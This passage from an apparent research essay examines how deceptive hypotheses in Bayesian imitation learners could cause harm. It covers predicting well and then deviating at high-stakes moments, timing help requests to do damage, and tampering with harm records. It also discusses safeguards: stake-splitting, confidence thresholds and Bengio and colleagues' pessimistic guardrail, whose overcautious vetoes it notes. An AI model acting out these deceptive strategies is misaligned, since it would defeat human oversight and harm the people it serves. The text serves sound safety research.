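In the example with a million decisions, six errors give an ordinary accuracy of 99.9994% wherever they fall. The importance-weighted accuracy is also 99.9994% on average if the errors fall at random, but about 45% if they all fall on the most important decisions.

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments whether this meant that an agent could make very few errors and still cause a catastrophe with one well-placed action. Demski agreed, and added that measuring quality by expected utility wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it averages over some distribution of situations, and a system with a high average could still be catastrophic in the real world. Shimi compared this to the theory of algorithms, where researchers often analyse the worst case because it is hard to find a distribution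 that represents the problems people will actually meet. He wondered whether an intermediate method from that field, which averages over small random changes to each case, would help.

A learner could also build the stakes into its updates by raising each likelihood to the power of the stake. A deviation that normally loses the hypothesis 4 bits would then lose it 4 million bits at a stake of 1,000,000, so the hypothesis could make only one such deviation. That one would still succeed, because the learner acts before it sees the outcome. Chance events would also shift the weights far too much. Suppose the true hypothesis gives rain a probability of 80% on a day with that same stake, a rival gives it 79%, and the day stays dry. The rival's odds against the true hypothesis would normally rise by a factor of 1.05. With the stake as the exponent, they would rise by a factor with more than 21,000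 digits, and the true hypothesis would lose practically all its weight.

Christiano suggested building the importance of decisions into the prior instead. He argued in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that if the beings inside a hypothesis simulate only important decisions, the learner should also care more about its decision when it might be facing an important one. If one decision in a thousand is important enough to simulate, as Xu guessed, the deceptive program has an advantage of about 10 bits. A better prior that removed those bits from a 20-bit lead would reduce the number of deviations from six to three. But Christiano's larger aim was a learner that can match whatever improvement the beings discover, and he didn't give an algorithm for that.

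Demski later distinguished ordinary problems with a prior, which statisticians can study through averages and long-run frequencies, from problems that concern one-time events. He considered the second kind central and thought it would require new concepts. The allocation model supports his view that averages are inadequate, since the same number of errors can produce either 66 or 6,000,000. It also shows that a bound on errors can still be useful if people can limit the effect of each error.

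### Limiting the stakes of each decision

If no decision can cause more than M in harm, k deviations can cause at most k × M. If the designers split each of the ten important decisions into 1,000 parts with stakes of 1,000 each, the total stakes stay the same, but the six worst errors cause 6,000 in harm instead of 6,000,000. The town could do something like this by releasing water in small stages and checking the river after each one.

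Dividing a decision into parts works only if the learner gets feedback on each part before it decides the next, and if the harms from different parts add up. It also requires people to know the stakes without relying on the learner's forecasts, because a deceptive hypothesis could make an important decision look minor. If the designers miss one decision with a stake of 1,000,000, the total harm from the worst six errors is 1,005,000. Some decisions, such as whether to launch a rocket, can't be divided.

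For important actions, the designers can require more confidence. Suppose the learner takes such an action only if the mixture gives it at least a 99.9% probability of being safe, and otherwise does nothing. A deceptive hypothesis then loses at least 10 bits each time it predicts that a dangerous action is safe, so a 20-bit lead allows two such deviations instead of six. But the learner will also refuse good actions whenever the true hypothesis gives them less than a 99.9% probability of being safe.

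Another possibility is to keep the stakes low until the learner has found the right hypothesis. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* explains why no fixed trial period can guarantee that a learner has done so if it asks its operators questions when its hypotheses disagree. If the hypotheses are programs of at most a given length, the best general bound on the learner's convergence time is the busy beaver function of that length, which is the longest time any program of that length can run before halting. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. A deceptive program could wait for such a computation to finish before deviating, so the operators would have to be ready to answer questions indefinitely.

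In the same comments, Kosoy proposed using her first AI only to help design a second one, and not deploying it in things like self-driving cars. She expected a trade-off between safety and capability, which people would have to manage according to outside dangers such as competing AIs. Her restriction removes many urgent decisions, but the design of the second AI may have higher stakes than all of them.

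### Choosing when the learner asks

Even if a learner asks for help whenever plausible hypotheses disagree, a deceptive hypothesis can still choose when the learner asks. Demski considered this a decisive objection in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. His deliberately silly example is a self-driving car that asks for help just when it needs to swerve to avoid a crash. Any question has some effect on the world, and he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could find a moment when that effect would be catastrophic.

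Cohen replied that an imitator predicts what the person would do after stepping in. If the person would crash because they were unprepared, the honest hypotheses predict the crash too, and the car will crash whether or not the person steps in. He suggested giving the human driver a few steps' warning and recording what they do once they understand the situation, so that the learner imitates a driver who is already paying attention. False alarms would increase the number of requests for help, but one person could supervise many cars.

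Cohen also argued that a deceptive hypothesis can use this channel only once, since the answer to the question removes the hypothesis. Choosing one moment out of about a million conveys 20 bits of information. He questioned what anyone could do with 20 unexplained bits, even if they trusted the source completely, and doubted that the bits could lead to human extinction. He also proposed adding a one-in-a-million chance of a question at every step. Demski wasn't persuaded that this would stop an intelligent adversary.

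Cohen accepted that security engineers may reasonably treat every channel as dangerous when they choose what to work on. But he thought estimating the probability of a disaster was a different task, and that a 20-bit channel might well be safe where an unlimited one was not. His argument is strong for harm that depends on sending a complicated message, but weaker for harm from the delay itself, which needs no message, so the designers also have to limit how much harm a pause can do.

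### Bounding harm by the worst plausible hypothesis

A bound can limit the probability of a harmful event instead of the number of errors. The main theorem in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* does this for events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, putting an upper limit on their probability when the imitator acts instead. This covers a single decisive catastrophe, which a limit on the number of errors doesn't. Christiano asked whether the imitator's chance of catastrophe could be kept within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's, which he thought would take at least on the order of 1/ε questions. Cohen thought it could, but his closest proven bound had a constant factor of about 40 and depended on the prior weight of the truth. He was 75% confident that this was a weakness of the proof and not of the algorithm.

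In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to any agent whose proposed actions can be checked in advance. They imagine a committee of equally wise people with different theories, one of which is correct. In a vote, the majority could overrule the member with the correct theory and approve a harmful action. But if the committee uses the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate can't be lower than the correct member's.

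Their guardrail applies this to the plausible hypotheses in a mixture, and rejects an action if any of them gives harm a probability above a chosen limit. The set of plausible hypotheses is the one that Cohen's imitation learner uses, with the same cutoff α. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth stays in the set forever, and in every round

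true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm given by any plausible hypothesis.

With this guardrail, a deceptive hypothesis that predicts a harmful action will be safe has no effect, however much weight it has, because the guardrail uses the most pessimistic hypothesis. It also doesn't matter how many deviations the deceptive hypothesis can make before losing its weight, or whether a decision would end feedback, because the guardrail checks each action before it is taken.

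But the cutoff has to be very low. If the designers switch on the guardrail after 60 observations in the running example, the truth has a weight of about one in a million. For 99% confidence, α must then be below about one in 100 million. To know how low to set the cutoff, the designers need a lower limit on the weight of the truth. If the truth isn't in the mixture, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

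A low cutoff also lets many hypotheses veto actions. A deceptive hypothesis can block a good action by predicting harm, though it can't make the guardrail approve a harmful one. A false alarm lowers the hypothesis's weight only if someone takes the action anyway and checks the result. At 4 bits per false alarm, the hypothesis can raise at most 12 before it falls below the cutoff. If nobody takes the action, the hypothesis can block it forever. Blocking an action can do great harm, for instance if the action is an evacuation. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help.

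Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound for independent observations from the same distribution. After enough data, the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm gives an estimate of harm at least as high as the true one. But a hypothesis that predicts correctly for years and then deviates doesn't predict the same distribution in every round, so this result excludes deceptive hypotheses by assumption, and only the bound with the very low cutoff covers them.

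Both bounds also assume that someone has defined harm and that the true hypothesis applies the definition correctly. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the records show harm. They make the same predictions until someone tampers with the records, so earlier data cannot favour one over the other. A low enough cutoff keeps both in the plausible set until then. Bengio and colleagues suggest that if tampering counts as harm, the system could try to prevent the first instance of tampering.

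They tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The agent knew ten yes-or-no features of each arm but had to learn which of them increased the reward. If a reward exceeded the average for the best arm, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so each pull of the best arm had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each guardrail.

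With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected very few actions and the agent often died early. Intermediate values performed about as well as a guardrail that used the mixture's average estimate of harm. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of the most dangerous arm.

Accurately estimating the risk of each action doesn't make a long series of actions safe. A guardrail that knew the true probabilities still allowed a fairly high death rate when it accepted risks of up to 10% per step. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would kill the agent about 93% of the time. The risk limit for each action therefore has to fall as the number of actions grows, which makes the guardrail reject more actions.

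The experiment tests caution under ordinary uncertainty. Its 1,024 possible reward rules all started with equal weight, and none was designed to predict well at first and mislead the agent later. The experiment also used exact posterior weights, which a large system would have to approximate with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for that network's errors, and how to ensure that an agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.
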